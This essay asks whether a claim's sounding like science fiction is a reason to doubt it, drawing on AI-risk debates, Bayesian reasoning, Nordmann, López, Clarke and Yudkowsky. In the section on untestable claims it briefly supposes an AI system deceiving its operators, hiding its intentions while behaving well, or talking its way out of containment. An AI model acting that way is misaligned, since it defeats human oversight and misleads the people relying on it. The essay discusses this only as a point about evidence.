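# When Science Fiction Came True, and Whether "It Sounds Like Science Fiction" Is a Reason for Doubt

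## What it means to say a claim sounds like science fiction

The science-fiction objection is the argument that a claim about the future deserves less belief, or less attention, because it sounds like science fiction. People raise it against forecasts of new technologies and warnings of new dangers. For example, ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (September 23, 2026) quoted Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne and a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, on the arguments that artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity. "I think they're sci-fi," he said, adding that they appeal to "a certain childish style of thinking" and help AI companies recruit.

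People usually say that a claim sounds like science fiction when it is speculative, meaning that it concerns a future technology or danger that nobody can yet test directly. A speculative claim may include a mechanism, which is the stated chain of causes that would produce the predicted result, or it may describe little more than the result. People who reject the objection often cite inventions that novelists described before engineers built them, while its defenders can cite faster-than-light ships, teleportation and antigravity, which remain fictional. Exchanging such lists rarely settles the disagreement, partly because the two sides are often arguing about different objections.

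### Three meanings of the objection

Someone who calls an idea science fiction may mean that it came from fiction, that it resembles fiction, or that nobody can test it yet.

The complaint about origins concerns how people came to hold a belief. In October 2026 the science writer Philip Ball argued in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry has set the terms of public debate by capitalizing on a long history of stories about intelligent machines. The cryptographer Matthew Green made a similar complaint more rudely, writing of people "who saw Terminator too many times". If the complaint is accurate, it removes a reason for belief, since a person who accepts a claim only because a film made it vivid has no evidence for it. It does not show that the claim is false, because someone else may have reached it by calculation.

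It is also easy to mistake the story someone uses to explain a worry for the source of that worry. The political scientist Daniel Drezner, in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, answered Green by citing the availability heuristic, the habit of reasoning from the examples that come to mind most easily. History has few examples of world-ending events, and even fewer that began with a new technology, so experts and laypeople use fictional ones. If Drezner is right, a reference to *The Terminator* shows how a person explains a worry but is weak evidence of where the worry came from.

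The complaint about resemblance is that storytellers arrange events for suspense, and a forecast with the same arrangement may reflect the same taste. The journalist Timothy B. Lee makes this case in *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots*, published in Understanding AI. He begins with the film *The Imitation Game*, in which the codebreaker Alan Turing has his decisive insight at a bar and races back to his machine. According to a reader's summary on the discussion site Tildes, Lee argues that films leave out the months or years of labor behind an invention, and that forecasts of an AI becoming superintelligent within days do the same. He also objects to the single villain, and to machines with human desires. His complaint is useful because it identifies particular steps in the forecast that can be examined. For example, how long each new version of a system takes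 to build is a factual question, and once it has been answered, the resemblance to a film is no further reason for doubt.

Another complaint is that the claim can't be tested. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), three founders of the AI company Mechanize, make this complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* about Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. They call the work "fundamentally untestable", though they allow that its ideas might make "interesting speculative fiction". They say it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof, but they do demand a theory that also makes predictions about existing systems, where it could turn out to be wrong.

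The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy takes the other side of that dispute in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) but grants part of the point. He writes that superintelligent systems do not exist, so nobody can test them for safety, and that the evidence of danger from them is weaker than the evidence of danger from systems already in use. He therefore calls doubt about the dangers of future systems "skepticism" and keeps the harsher word "denial" for doubt about the dangers of existing ones.

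An exchange on the forum LessWrong shows people talking past each other because they mean different things by "it sounds like science fiction". The post *Current AI harms are also sci-fi* takes the objection to be that an idea came from fiction. It answers that this would also disqualify present-day harms, such as predictive policing, that appeared in stories of the 1950s. A commenter replied that hardly anyone argues that way. The commenter suggested that people usually mean there is no clear sign of the thing happening soon and no obvious path to it through "well understood and verified phenomena", since each step requires something else that so far exists only in stories. A worked-out mechanism would address that argument far better than a list of novelists who happened to be right.

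Speculative claims, by definition, cannot yet be tested directly, so that fact alone cannot separate the good ones from the bad. They do differ in how many steps of their mechanism people can check today. Where the steps cannot be checked, this limits how confident anyone can be in either making or denying the claim.

### What a speculative claim asserts

A speculative claim may assert up to four things: that something is possible, when it will come, how large its effects will be, and that it will do harm. People tend to accept or reject these assertions together, although each needs a different kind of evidence.

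In Yampolskiy's survey of objections to AI risk, critics dispute each part separately. "Superintelligence is Impossible" denies the possibility. "Too Far" accepts it, at least for the sake of argument, but disputes the date. "Superintelligence Would (Probably) Not Be Catastrophic" disputes the scale of the damage. "Superintelligence is Benevolence" allows for effects of any size, provided they are good.

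A thing is physically possible if the laws of nature allow it, and technically possible if people have the knowledge, materials and tools to build it. A typical speculative claim is that something is physically possible and will become technically possible later. The fact that nobody can build it today is therefore much stronger evidence that it won't arrive soon than that it is physically impossible.

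Critics who call a claim science fiction may be doubting different parts of it. The computer scientist Cal Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, complains of "sci-fi scenarios". He says that nobody knows whether superintelligent machines are possible and that, if they are, building them still requires many key technical innovations. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, praises Yudkowsky and Soares's book as "entertaining science fiction" but presumes that superintelligence will arrive eventually. He doubts that it would lead to extinction, a step he says he has never seen anyone explain with sophistication. Good evidence that superintelligence is possible would therefore answer Newport's first doubt but would not address Marcus's.

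The same care applies to claims whose outcome people already know. Suppose a forecaster predicts that a certain machine will exist within ten years and put half of all clerks out of work. The machine appears after sixty years, and the clerks keep their jobs. The forecaster was right that the machine was possible but wrong about when it would appear and how it would affect jobs, and anyone who acted on the forecast would have wasted fifty years of preparation. Saying that a piece of science fiction "came true" is therefore incomplete without saying which part did.

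### Base rates and likelihood ratios

The LessWrong commenter outlined how much a claim's sounding like science fiction should change anyone's mind. The more often things that exist only in science fiction become real, the weaker the evidence this gives against the claim. Probability theory makes this exact with two quantities.

The base rate is the share of claims of a given kind that turn out true, so it requires a defined class of claims and a count. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay on estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe, offers the London merchant John Graunt as a model. In 1662 Graunt used parish death records to calculate that roughly 36 of every 100 children born in the city would die before their sixth birthday, and anyone with the same records could repeat his calculation. A base rate for speculative claims would need a comparable record that covers failures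 as thoroughly as successes.

The likelihood ratio is how much more often a sign appears with true claims than with false ones. Here the sign is that the claim sounds like science fiction. A ratio of 1 means that the sign carries no information, a ratio below 1 counts against the claim, and a ratio above 1 counts in its favor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives the rule for combining the two quantities, which is simplest in terms of odds (the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false):

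odds after noticing the sign = odds before × likelihood ratio

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a claim has a 5% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 19. If 80% of true claims about radical technology sound like science fiction and 90% of false ones do, the likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.90, or about 0.89, so sounding like science fiction lowers the chance only to about 4.5%. Suppose instead that we compare the claim with all claims about the future, including ordinary ones about budgets and bridges, and that 2% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones sound like science fiction. The ratio is then 0.10, and the chance falls from 5% to about 0.5%.

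| Invented figures | Claims about radical technology | All claims about the future |
|---|---|---|
| True claims that sound like science fiction | 80% | 2% |
| False claims that sound like science fiction | 90% | 20% |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| Chance of truth, starting from 5% | 4.5% | 0.5% |

Imagine 1,000 claims, of which 50, or 5%, are true. With the radical-technology figures, 40 of the true claims and 855 of the false ones sound like science fiction, so a claim that sounds like science fiction has a 40 in 895 chance of being true. That is about 4.5%, so the objection is nearly worthless. With the figures for all claims, the chance is 1 in 191, about a tenth of the original 5%. The strength of the objection therefore depends on the comparison class.

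The starting chance and the ratio have to come from the same class of claims, so which column is right depends on what went into the 5%. That figure is low for claims about the future in general, many of which are safe and boring. Anyone who starts at 5% has probably already marked the claim down for being about radical technology, and applying the ratio of 0.10 would mark it down again for the same reason. Suppose instead that a third of all claims about the future come true, which is another invented number. The odds then start at 1 to 2, the ratio of 0.10 takes them to 1 to 20, and the chance ends at about 4.8%, roughly where the calculation for radical technology began.

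So whether a claim sounds like science fiction can be informative to someone who knows nothing else about it, but is almost uninformative to someone who already knows that it concerns a radical technology. With a 4.5% chance of being true, the claim is still probably false, but nearly all of the doubt comes from the base rate. A critic who says "that's science fiction" and means "claims of this kind hardly ever come true" is appealing to a base rate, and should be ready to say which kind of claim they mean and how many have come true.

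### Selection on the outcome and hindsight

Selection on the outcome means drawing a lesson only from cases chosen because they came true, or only from cases that failed. The LessWrong post *Many important technologies start out as science fiction before becoming real* draws on successes in this way. The post says that people who spend years imagining plausible technology will "often land some solid hits", which is very likely true, but enough attempts will produce hits at almost any success rate. The share of real technologies that began in fiction can also be very different from the share of fictional technologies that became real. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this kind of gap with mortality figures. About 57% of the Americans who died in 2000 were 75 or older, but only about 8% of Americans of that age died that year. A list of only teleportation, antigravity and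 faster-than-light travel has the opposite fault, because it leaves out everything that worked.

Hindsight means judging a past belief by what people learned later instead of by what they knew then. If a careful person gives each of twenty unrelated claims a 5% chance, one of them should come true on average, and that one success does not show that the person was careless. A believer whose claim comes true may also have had poor reasons for it. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the prospect of power from atoms, which his colleague Leo Szilard took seriously. Whether Rutherford was unreasonable depends on the physics of 1933 and on what either man could have found out at the time. Hindsight also affects which claims sound like science fiction. An invention stops sounding like science fiction once people own one, so a modern reader who collects claims that still sound that way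 will gather mostly those that have not come true. Anyone counting fairly has to record how each claim sounded when somebody first made it.

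## The case for discounting such claims

People who dismiss a claim as science fiction rarely argue the point at length. Criticism of the idea that AI could wipe out humanity, for example, appears mostly in news media and opinion pieces, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found hardly any scholarly work that develops it rigorously. Some of the most careful versions of the objection come from a 2000s dispute over nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. The case for discounting speculative claims rests on four arguments, and a person can accept any one without the others.

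### Most radical predictions fail

The simplest argument applies to people who lack the expertise to check a claim. They can't judge the physics, but they may know that most predictions of radical new technology fail. The exact failure rate is hard to measure, but as long as it is high, an outsider who doubts every such prediction will usually be right.

Suppose again that 5 of every 100 radical claims are true. An outsider who doubts all 100 makes 5 mistakes. Suppose another outsider judges each claim separately, accepting 70% of the true ones and rejecting 70% of the false ones. On average, that person rejects 1.5 true claims and accepts 28.5 false ones, for a total of 30 mistakes. To do better than blanket doubt, an outsider would have to be more than 19 times as likely to accept a true claim as a false one. An expert might manage that, but few people could in a field they have never studied.

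The result depends heavily on the base rate. If 30 of every 100 radical claims came true, the outsider who tries to pick out the true ones and the outsider who doubts everything would each make 30 mistakes. The calculation also treats a missed danger and a false alarm as equally bad, which is reasonable for deciding what to believe but less so for deciding what to prepare for.

There is reason to expect distant predictions to do worst. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in the magazine Noema, the AI researchers Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues argue that the unknowns in a fast-moving field "grow exponentially" as a forecast reaches further ahead. They recommend forecasting near-term AI developments but consider it impractical to plan around distant ones.

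People usually answer blanket doubt by listing inventors who were once mocked. The astronomer Carl Sagan replied to such lists by granting that people had laughed at Columbus, the steamboat builder Robert Fulton and the Wright brothers, then adding, "But they also laughed at Bozo the clown." He was writing about defenders of fringe beliefs who respond to criticism by comparing themselves to ridiculed geniuses. Today in Science History's *Bozo Quotes* traces the remark to page 34 of *Broca's Brain*, Sagan's 1979 essay collection.

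His point is that these examples were selected for their success. People remember the mockery of the Wright brothers because the airplane flew. Someone mocked for predicting a machine that never worked is unlikely to appear in a history of technology. A list of mocked geniuses therefore doesn't show how often mocked people turn out to be right. Columbus is a poor example anyway, since the scholars who doubted him were right that Asia lay much farther west than he thought. Sagan's remark removes one reason for believing mocked people, but it does not show that they are usually wrong. The evidence for that has to come from the low success rate.

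This argument supports the objection when the complaint is that a claim resembles other radical predictions. An outsider who can't assess the mechanism can still notice the resemblance and give the claim the same low chance of being true.

### From "if" to "then"

A forecast can also mislead people through the conclusions they draw from it. In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher and historian of science Alfred Nordmann examined how ethicists discussed human enhancement, by which he meant technologies that would remove human limits, such as treatments that end aging or implants that connect minds to machines. He noticed that these discussions kept using sentences that begin with a technology that might be possible and end with a consequence that needs attention now. Readers end up treating the technology as inevitable, although nobody has given them a reason to think it more likely than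 it was at the start. Nordmann calls this "foreshortening the conditional".

Nordmann's clearest example is an argument about immortality. It starts from a conditional he accepts, that if people were ever able to conquer aging, they would have to ask whether withholding immortality amounted to murder. The next step is a moral premise. Nordmann quotes Aubrey de Grey, a campaigner for research on aging, who sees no difference between preventing a death through medicine and preventing one by defeating aging. The argument then moves to a very different conditional, that anyone who questions whether research can deliver immortality within a relevant period is complicit in murder. The conclusion is that everyone has a duty to support the research, however remote its chance of success.

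The original question was about people who refuse to provide an existing treatment, but the accusation is aimed at people who doubt that a treatment will exist. The argument also no longer includes the chance of success, which should largely determine how much support the research deserves.

Nordmann finds the same pattern in writers with less dramatic aims. James Wilsdon of the British think tank Demos, who wanted an open public debate about enhancement, wrote as though the technologies were already leaving "the pages of science fiction" for the laboratory and would later go on sale. Nordmann points out that Wilsdon covers an enormous distance in half a sentence. A Guardian article called its forecast of routine brain implants within 30 years anything but far-fetched, on the grounds that other people's scenarios were more extreme. Nordmann complains that this assessment did not draw on any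 cognitive scientists or medical researchers.

Extrapolation can have the same effect. According to the draft minutes of a workshop on brain–computer interfaces, devices that let paralyzed patients spell out words had improved from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 bits, or about five letters, four years later. The minutes included a projection that, assuming "a similar rate of progress", the devices might match natural speech by 2020. The projected speed depends heavily on what "similar" means. Adding 38 bits every four years gives 173 bits a minute in 2020, or about 22 letters, while multiplying by 20 every four years gives more than a million bits. Nordmann's own objection is more basic. He argues that choosing letters through concentration is not an early stage of transmitting thoughts, so progress in the first is not a trend that leads to the second.

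He also thinks this way of arguing puts the burden of proof on the wrong people. Ordinarily, someone who wants society to act on a danger has to produce evidence of it. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord had suggested that much opposition to enhancement might come from status quo bias, an inappropriate preference for the way things are, and they proposed a test for detecting it. Nordmann thinks this requires people who decline to prepare for an unknown future to justify themselves, if only by proving they are unbiased. He makes a similar complaint about Bostrom's argument that, because nobody can rule out human-level AI by 2050, people should consider what would follow from it. AI's progress in the twenty years since has made that a weaker example for Nordmann, but his point about who should provide evidence does not depend on it.

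Nordmann argues that "ethical concern is a scarce resource" and that people waste it on incredible futures. While ethicists debated machines that would read thoughts, doctors were already treating patients with deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes alter movement and mood when switched on. He considers this treatment far more deserving of ethicists' attention. He also says that talk of molecular manufacturing, the proposed construction of goods by machines that position individual molecules, overshadowed the new materials that nanotechnologists were actually developing. These comparisons make it plausible that speculation displaced more useful work, but Nordmann does not measure how much attention each subject received.

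One objection is that the same reasoning would justify dismissing any warning about the future, including warnings about global warming. Nordmann addresses this in a footnote. He gives the example, as an illustration and not a forecast, of a warning that the Netherlands will be under water in a few decades if the climate keeps warming as it has. This warning also has an "if" and an alarming "then", but he says that people respond to it differently. They ask whether there is reason to believe that the trend will continue and whether anyone can stop it, instead of going straight to the ethics of life under water. Both questions are about the present and the past, where evidence is available.

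Nordmann adds that the warning about warming assumes no new human capabilities or breakthroughs in basic science. He also notes that a physical model predicts the warming as the natural consequence of conditions people have already created. So a person can accept his argument and still take some alarming forecasts seriously. The test is whether anyone has examined the present conditions that determine whether the "if" can come true. The immortality argument fails that test because it goes from a possible treatment to a duty without examining those conditions. It also blurs the difference between physical and technical possibility, as Nordmann says many promises about nanotechnology do. Even if no law of nature forbids repairing an aging body indefinitely, that is little evidence that anyone can learn to do it.

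Nordmann's argument supports the complaint that a claim can't yet be tested, and particularly that people act as if it already had been. He doesn't object to ideas that come from fiction. He writes that philosophers have long used improbable scenarios to explore what people value, but "they do not take them seriously enough to believe them." His conclusion is mainly about what deserves attention, so someone who agrees with him may consider immortality just as likely as before but decline to debate its ethics yet.

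### How storytelling makes a technology seem close

Nordmann describes the jump from possible to inevitable within a sentence. In *Bridging the Gaps*, José López (2004) looks at how whole texts produce a similar effect. Promoters of nanotechnology were then announcing the next industrial revolution, but two of the most prominent, Mihail Roco and William Sims Bainbridge, admitted that the field was "still in its infancy" and could make only rudimentary structures with some control. López argues that writers used narrative devices from science fiction to fill the gap between what was promised and what the field could do.

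Other fields also promise more than they can deliver, and López compares nanotechnology with the Human Genome Project, whose promoters spoke of a blueprint or encyclopedia of life. Those metaphors at least limited the promises to living things. Nanotechnologists described themselves as builders and atoms as their building blocks, and since everything is made of atoms, this set no limit on what they might build. A 1999 US government brochure was titled *Nanotechnology: Shaping the World Atom by Atom*. López says the image of rebuilding the world allowed writers to borrow from science fiction, which specializes in inventing worlds.

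His most detailed example is *Engines of Creation*, in which the engineer Eric Drexler predicted assemblers, molecular machines that could make almost anything from common materials. Drexler proposed that engineers first use the protein machines in living cells to make tiny parts out of materials other than protein, then build the assemblers from those parts. Self-copying assemblers, directed by tiny computers, would then transform manufacturing and medicine. None of these assemblers existed, but López says the book makes their arrival seem unavoidable.

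López identifies several devices that create this impression. One is the "sublime chronotope", a literary critic's term for a fictional space and time with its own grand laws. Drexler describes the familiar world entirely in terms of atoms and machines. Chipping flint into arrowheads and machining aluminum for spaceships become cruder and finer ways of arranging atoms, and illness and old age become atoms in the wrong places. To a reader who accepts this description, a machine that puts atoms in the right places seems the obvious next tool. Drexler also presents history as a single process that leads from molecules to minds and machines, so that, in López's words, the present promises the future "as the acorn promises the oak". The breakthrough is what critics call a novum, the new thing that separates a fictional world from the reader's own.

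Scientists who wanted distance from Drexler also compared his work to science fiction. In 1996 Gary Stix, a writer at Scientific American, likened it to the romances of Jules Verne and H.G. Wells, suggesting that real nanotechnology lay elsewhere. López does not accept that division. His other main text is *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, edited by Roco and Bainbridge, which he places firmly in the mainstream. He finds its narrative structure more like Drexler's than one would expect, although its claims differ. If he is right, anyone who discounts Drexler for writing like a novelist should also discount some of Drexler's respectable critics.

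López reads two texts closely, so he can show that they use these devices but not how common the devices are. The devices would be evidence against a claim only if they appeared less often in forecasts that came true than in those that failed, and López does not compare the two. He also does not say that storytelling makes a claim false. He sets aside whether assemblers could work, and he agrees with the scholar Donna Haraway that all accounts of the world, including scientific ones, contain stories. Some of what he treats as narrative is also argument. Drexler's observation that cells already contain working molecular machines is real evidence that such machines are physically possible, though it is much weaker evidence that people could build universal assemblers, and it does not indicate when they might do so.

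The study offers the best support for the complaint that a claim sounds like science fiction, because it explains how the resemblance could mislead. A reader who finishes Drexler's book convinced that assemblers are coming may owe some of that confidence to the way he tells the story. The remedy is to subtract that part and see how much confidence the evidence alone supports.

### Claims that no observation could count against

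The complaint that a claim is untestable can also stand alone, whatever the style in which someone presents it. Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, provide an unusually explicit version. They used several large language models to break down interviews from the Lex Fridman Podcast into premises and conclusions. One of the speakers was the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who rejects the idea that AI threatens human existence. In shortened form, much of his argument runs as follows:

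1. Arguments for the danger contain no testable hypothesis or predictive model, and nothing could prove them wrong.
2. Claims like that are religious speculation and not science.
3. Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof.
4. The claim that AI will destroy humanity is extraordinary (unstated).
5. The arguments contradict themselves, since they imagine a system powerful enough to destroy the world but so limited that a bug or a blindly followed rule could derail it.
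6. A self-contradictory argument can't be a sound scientific claim (unstated).
7. Arguments that are both unfalsifiable and contradictory are unfounded speculation (unstated).

The models supplied the unstated premises on the assumption that Andreessen's reasoning was meant to be coherent, so those premises are a reconstruction. The paper also does not assess whether his argument is sound.

Likelihood ratios make the point about testing clearer. In an interview that Truong and colleagues compare with Andreessen's, Eliezer Yudkowsky says that the critical moment comes when an AI system can deceive its operators or talk its way out of containment. Suppose an outsider observes a system behaving well. A safe system would behave well, but so might a dangerous one hiding its intentions. The observation is about equally likely in both cases, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. If every possible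 observation were like that, the odds would never move from their starting point, which is low for radical predictions in general.

This gives the outsider a reason not to raise the odds, but no reason to lower them, because evidence that can't count against a claim can't refute it. Andreessen's charge of contradiction is different because a reader can assess it without any observation, by checking whether people who warn of the danger describe a machine that is brilliant and stupid in the same respect.

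Most of the argument about testing depends on its first premise, a factual claim about what other people have written, which may be true of some warnings and not others. When Truong and colleagues compared the AI scientist Yann LeCun's optimism with Roman Yampolskiy's pessimism, they traced the disagreement to three questions that they consider researchable, including whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace. An outsider has something to weigh when a warning depends on such questions. Andreessen's argument therefore supports the strict form of the complaint about testability, and only against claims that fit every possible observation.

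Someone might accept all this and still say that a danger deserves attention because so much is at stake. Richards and colleagues compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the punishment for wrongly disbelieving is eternal damnation. The usual way to rank dangers is to multiply the harm each would do by its probability. If someone treats human extinction as an infinite harm, the result is infinite whether the probability is one in ten or one in a trillion, so evidence about how likely the danger is cannot change its rank. The criticism does not apply to someone who treats the harm as enormous but finite, because they still have to say how likely the danger is.

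The essay's other argument is about limited attention. Governments can pass only so many laws in a year, and researchers can't study every risk at once. Richards and colleagues were responding to a May 2023 statement in which AI experts said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They worry that this would draw effort away from harms that researchers have already documented, including mass surveillance, biased decisions and the misuse of AI by authoritarian governments. They also think that giving priority to extinction risk may make it harder to deal with known harms, while work on known harms does not hinder efforts to prevent extinction.

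The essay gives examples of how this could happen. Rules against the open release of AI models might help prevent an uncontrollable system, but they could also make it harder to require transparency or prevent monopolies. Researchers who have to fill in questionnaires about existential risk might spend less time asking whether their results are reproducible. These conflicts are plausible, but the essay does not measure how much attention or money has actually been diverted by warnings about extinction.

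Richards and colleagues accept that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction and, unlike Andreessen, do not claim that evidence cannot bear on the danger. They describe what would have to happen first. To do without people, for example, an AI would need automated mines, power plants, chip factories and shipping, since people now supply everything that AI runs on. They expect each major step toward such an economy to give people a chance to notice the danger growing and intervene. Their case for addressing present harms first depends on those chances coming in time, because if the danger gave no warning, there would be no later point at which to change priorities.

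The argument from attention thus depends on only a mild version of the complaint about testing, that surveillance and bias can already be studied in a way that extinction cannot. The argument gives a reason to pay less attention to the distant danger, even for someone who still thinks it just as likely. Richards and colleagues want some research on extinction risks to continue, but they object to making it one of the world's highest priorities.

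## The case against discounting them

People who object to dismissing strange claims disagree about how far to go. Some argue that confident dismissals have been wrong so often that strangeness should not count against a claim at all. Others argue that strangeness is weak evidence against a claim, and that we should set it aside once someone has examined the mechanism. Most of the famous examples come from people who hold the stronger view, but the moderate view is easier to defend.

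### Clarke's two kinds of failure

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke made the best-known collection of failed dismissals. His *Hazards of Prophecy* (1962) sorts experts who wrongly called something impossible into two groups. Those with a failure of nerve had all the relevant facts but could not accept what followed from them. Those with a failure of imagination reasoned correctly from the known facts but did not allow for the possibility that the most important fact was still undiscovered.

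Clarke's examples of failures of nerve come mostly from flight and rocketry. At about the time the Wright brothers were building their airplane, the astronomer Simon Newcomb claimed to have demonstrated that no combination of known materials, machines and forces could carry people long distances through the air. Earlier writers had published the basic facts of aeronautics, and Clarke thought Newcomb had tried to apply them without understanding the subject.

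In 1926 Professor A. W. Bickerton argued that nitroglycerin could not escape the Earth even if it had nothing to carry. A projectile has to travel at about 7 miles a second to escape, and he calculated that each gram would need 15,180 calories of energy, while nitroglycerin releases less than 1,500. His arithmetic was right, but the fuel does not have to escape. A rocket can burn most of it fairly close to the Earth, as long as the energy goes into the payload. His figures show only that each pound of payload would need at least ten pounds of nitroglycerin, and in practice much more, because the rocket also has to lift its tanks and motors.

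The astronomer J. W. Campbell published a longer calculation in 1941 and concluded that a rocket would have to weigh a million tons at takeoff to carry one pound to the Moon and back. Clarke put the correct figure at roughly one ton. Campbell had assumed a wasteful route and an acceleration so gentle that the rocket would burn most of its fuel fighting gravity at low altitude. He could have found his mistake by consulting the better results that the rocket pioneer Robert Goddard had published years earlier through the Smithsonian Institution.

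Clarke was kinder to people who lacked imagination. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that astronomers could never learn what the stars are made of. They later did so with the spectroscope, which identifies chemical elements from the light they give off or absorb, but Clarke did not blame Comte for failing to foresee it. He put Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power in the same group, since nobody had yet discovered uranium fission.

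Clarke also imagined telling a scientist in 1890 that bringing two pieces of a certain metal together would release as much energy as burning ten thousand tons of coal. The scientist would have called this magic, and could have explained that it required more than a million times the energy of the most powerful chemical reaction. Clarke used the example to show how much the future can surprise people. It also shows that a dismissal can be reasonable and still be wrong, because in 1890 nobody could have given the scientist a good reason to believe it.

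### Testing Clarke's law

Clarke drew on these cases for his law that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when calling something possible, but "very probably wrong" when calling something impossible. Clarke was partly joking, since he defined "elderly" in physics as over thirty, but people often cite the law as a serious lesson from history.

Clarke's examples cannot support his law, because he chose them by looking for experts who had been wrong. His collection would look the same whether most experts who called something impossible were wrong or only one in a thousand was. He mentioned perpetual motion only to contrast it with the light bulb. If he had counted the scientists who rejected perpetual-motion machines, he would have added a long series of correct dismissals. He also didn't compare elderly scientists with young ones, so his examples do not show that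 age makes any difference.

A fuller collection would still be skewed. One working machine can prove that something is possible, but years of failure cannot prove that it is impossible, because someone might succeed next year. So even if scientists judged both kinds of question equally well, the cases that experience had settled would mostly show them right when they called something possible and wrong when they called something impossible. The exceptions are claims that break a well-tested law of nature, such as the conservation of energy. People can reject these claims without waiting to see whether anyone succeeds.

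A claim that something is possible is much easier to refute if it includes a date. In 1999 Francis Collins, who directed the National Human Genome Research Institute, described a medical visit in 2010 in which a healthy 23-year-old would take a set of genetic tests and receive drugs chosen to prevent heart disease. King, Whitaker and Jones found in *Speculative Ethics* (2011) that medicine had not reached that level by 2010, so Collins was wrong about the date, though he may have been right that such care was possible. One of Clarke's own cases is similarly ambiguous. In December 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had led American wartime research, told a Senate committee that an accurate 3,000-mile missile was "impossible for many years". The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile twelve years later, in 1957, so whether Bush was wrong depends partly on what he meant by "many years".

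Clarke also concluded that people will eventually achieve anything theoretically possible if they want it enough. This claim is nearly impossible to test, because a believer can explain any failure by saying that people did not want it enough. It also can't be used to predict when something will be achieved. Charles Babbage worked out the principles of automatic computing in the early nineteenth century and received £17,000 from the British government, but he completed only a small part of his machine because nobody could make its gears precisely enough. Clarke thought Babbage had been born a hundred years too soon. Someone in 1830 would have been right to doubt that Babbage would ever finish his machine, but wrong to dismiss computers as impossible.

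Clarke's cases do support the narrower lesson that experts can make basic mistakes about subjects close to their own, and that other people can sometimes find those mistakes at the time. Bickerton's argument failed at a particular step, which a reader could have checked without knowing how often professors are wrong about the future.

### When absurdity misleads

In *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) tried to explain such mistakes by the absurdity heuristic, the habit of judging an event improbable because it does not resemble what usually happens. The habit often gives the right answer, as when someone doubts that an object will fall upward. Yudkowsky identified three situations in which it becomes a bias.

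Seeming absurd is most clearly a poor reason to doubt a claim when someone knows the underlying laws. A rising helium balloon looks absurd to a person who knows only that objects fall, but someone who can calculate its motion should trust the calculation. People can also have good abstract evidence, such as statistics, and ignore it because the conclusion seems ridiculous. Finally, familiar patterns may not last as long as a forecast requires. Yudkowsky thinks everyday life changes so much over fifty years that an accurate description of the future will usually sound absurd. He adds that this does not make everything possible, since as far as anyone knows, no event of the twentieth century violated the conservation of energy.

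His boldest claim is that over the past few centuries people would have done better to say "I don't know" than to judge claims by how absurd they seemed. One reader objected in the comments that the absurd things that happened are "a highly self-selected sample" and that the result would probably be different for all the predictions people made in 1900. The same reader later added that the discussion had confused two senses of "absurd", which can mean implausible on the surface or almost certainly false.

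That distinction matters a lot when people score forecasts. One way to compare two forecasters is to multiply the probabilities each gave to what happened and prefer the one with the higher product. On a yes-or-no question, "I don't know" amounts to a forecast of 50%. The table shows what share of absurd-sounding claims would have to come true for someone who always said 50% to outscore someone who dismissed them all.

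| Chance the critic gives each claim | Share that must come true for 50% to do better |
|---|---|
| 1% | About 15% |
| 0.1% | About 10% |
| One in a million | About 5% |

If 5% of such claims come true, a critic who gives each a 1% chance does far better than someone who says "I don't know". A critic who gives each a one-in-a-million chance does only about as well as the person who says "I don't know". So Yudkowsky could be right about people who say "Absurd!" with near certainty, but his claim is much less plausible for people who only mean "unlikely".

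Yudkowsky returned to the subject with Nate Soares in *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, published on the website of their 2025 book. They conclude that first intuitions are often a poor guide to drastic change, even for renowned experts. The physicist Enrico Fermi, for example, initially thought a nuclear chain reaction was only a remote possibility. Yudkowsky and Soares ask what physical argument he had, and point out that large consequences do not by themselves prevent an event from happening. This is a good reply to anyone who rejects a claim only because it would change the world.

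Yudkowsky and Soares give a weaker answer to Fermi's defenders. Some people have suggested that Fermi could have reasoned from the fact that the Earth had never exploded in a chain reaction. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that he was wrong, and that people can always find plausible arguments against true claims. But people can also find plausible arguments for false ones, and judging Fermi's reasoning by the result is hindsight. Their better reply is that engineers can deliberately arrange atoms in ways that do not occur naturally, which someone could have pointed out at the time.

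On his blog The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly describes an even stronger position, in which every believable prediction is wrong and every correct one is unbelievable. If this were true, sounding like science fiction would count in a claim's favor, but only slightly. All true claims would sound that way, and if 90% of false ones did too, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.1, which would raise a claim's chance of being true from 5% to only 5.5%.

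### A rule that is almost always right

The moderate version accepts that most strange claims are false. In *Heuristics That Almost Always Work*, a 2022 essay on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander describes people who follow rules that are right 99.9% of the time. A security guard ignores every noise because he assumes it is the wind, and a futurist answers every prediction of upheaval by saying that nothing will change. Alexander says a rock with the rule written on it could replace each of them. Their rules fail only in the rare cases that people hired them to notice.

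The outsider who doubts all 100 radical claims is wrong about only 5, but those 5 are all the true ones. Blanket doubt therefore cannot help anyone find them.

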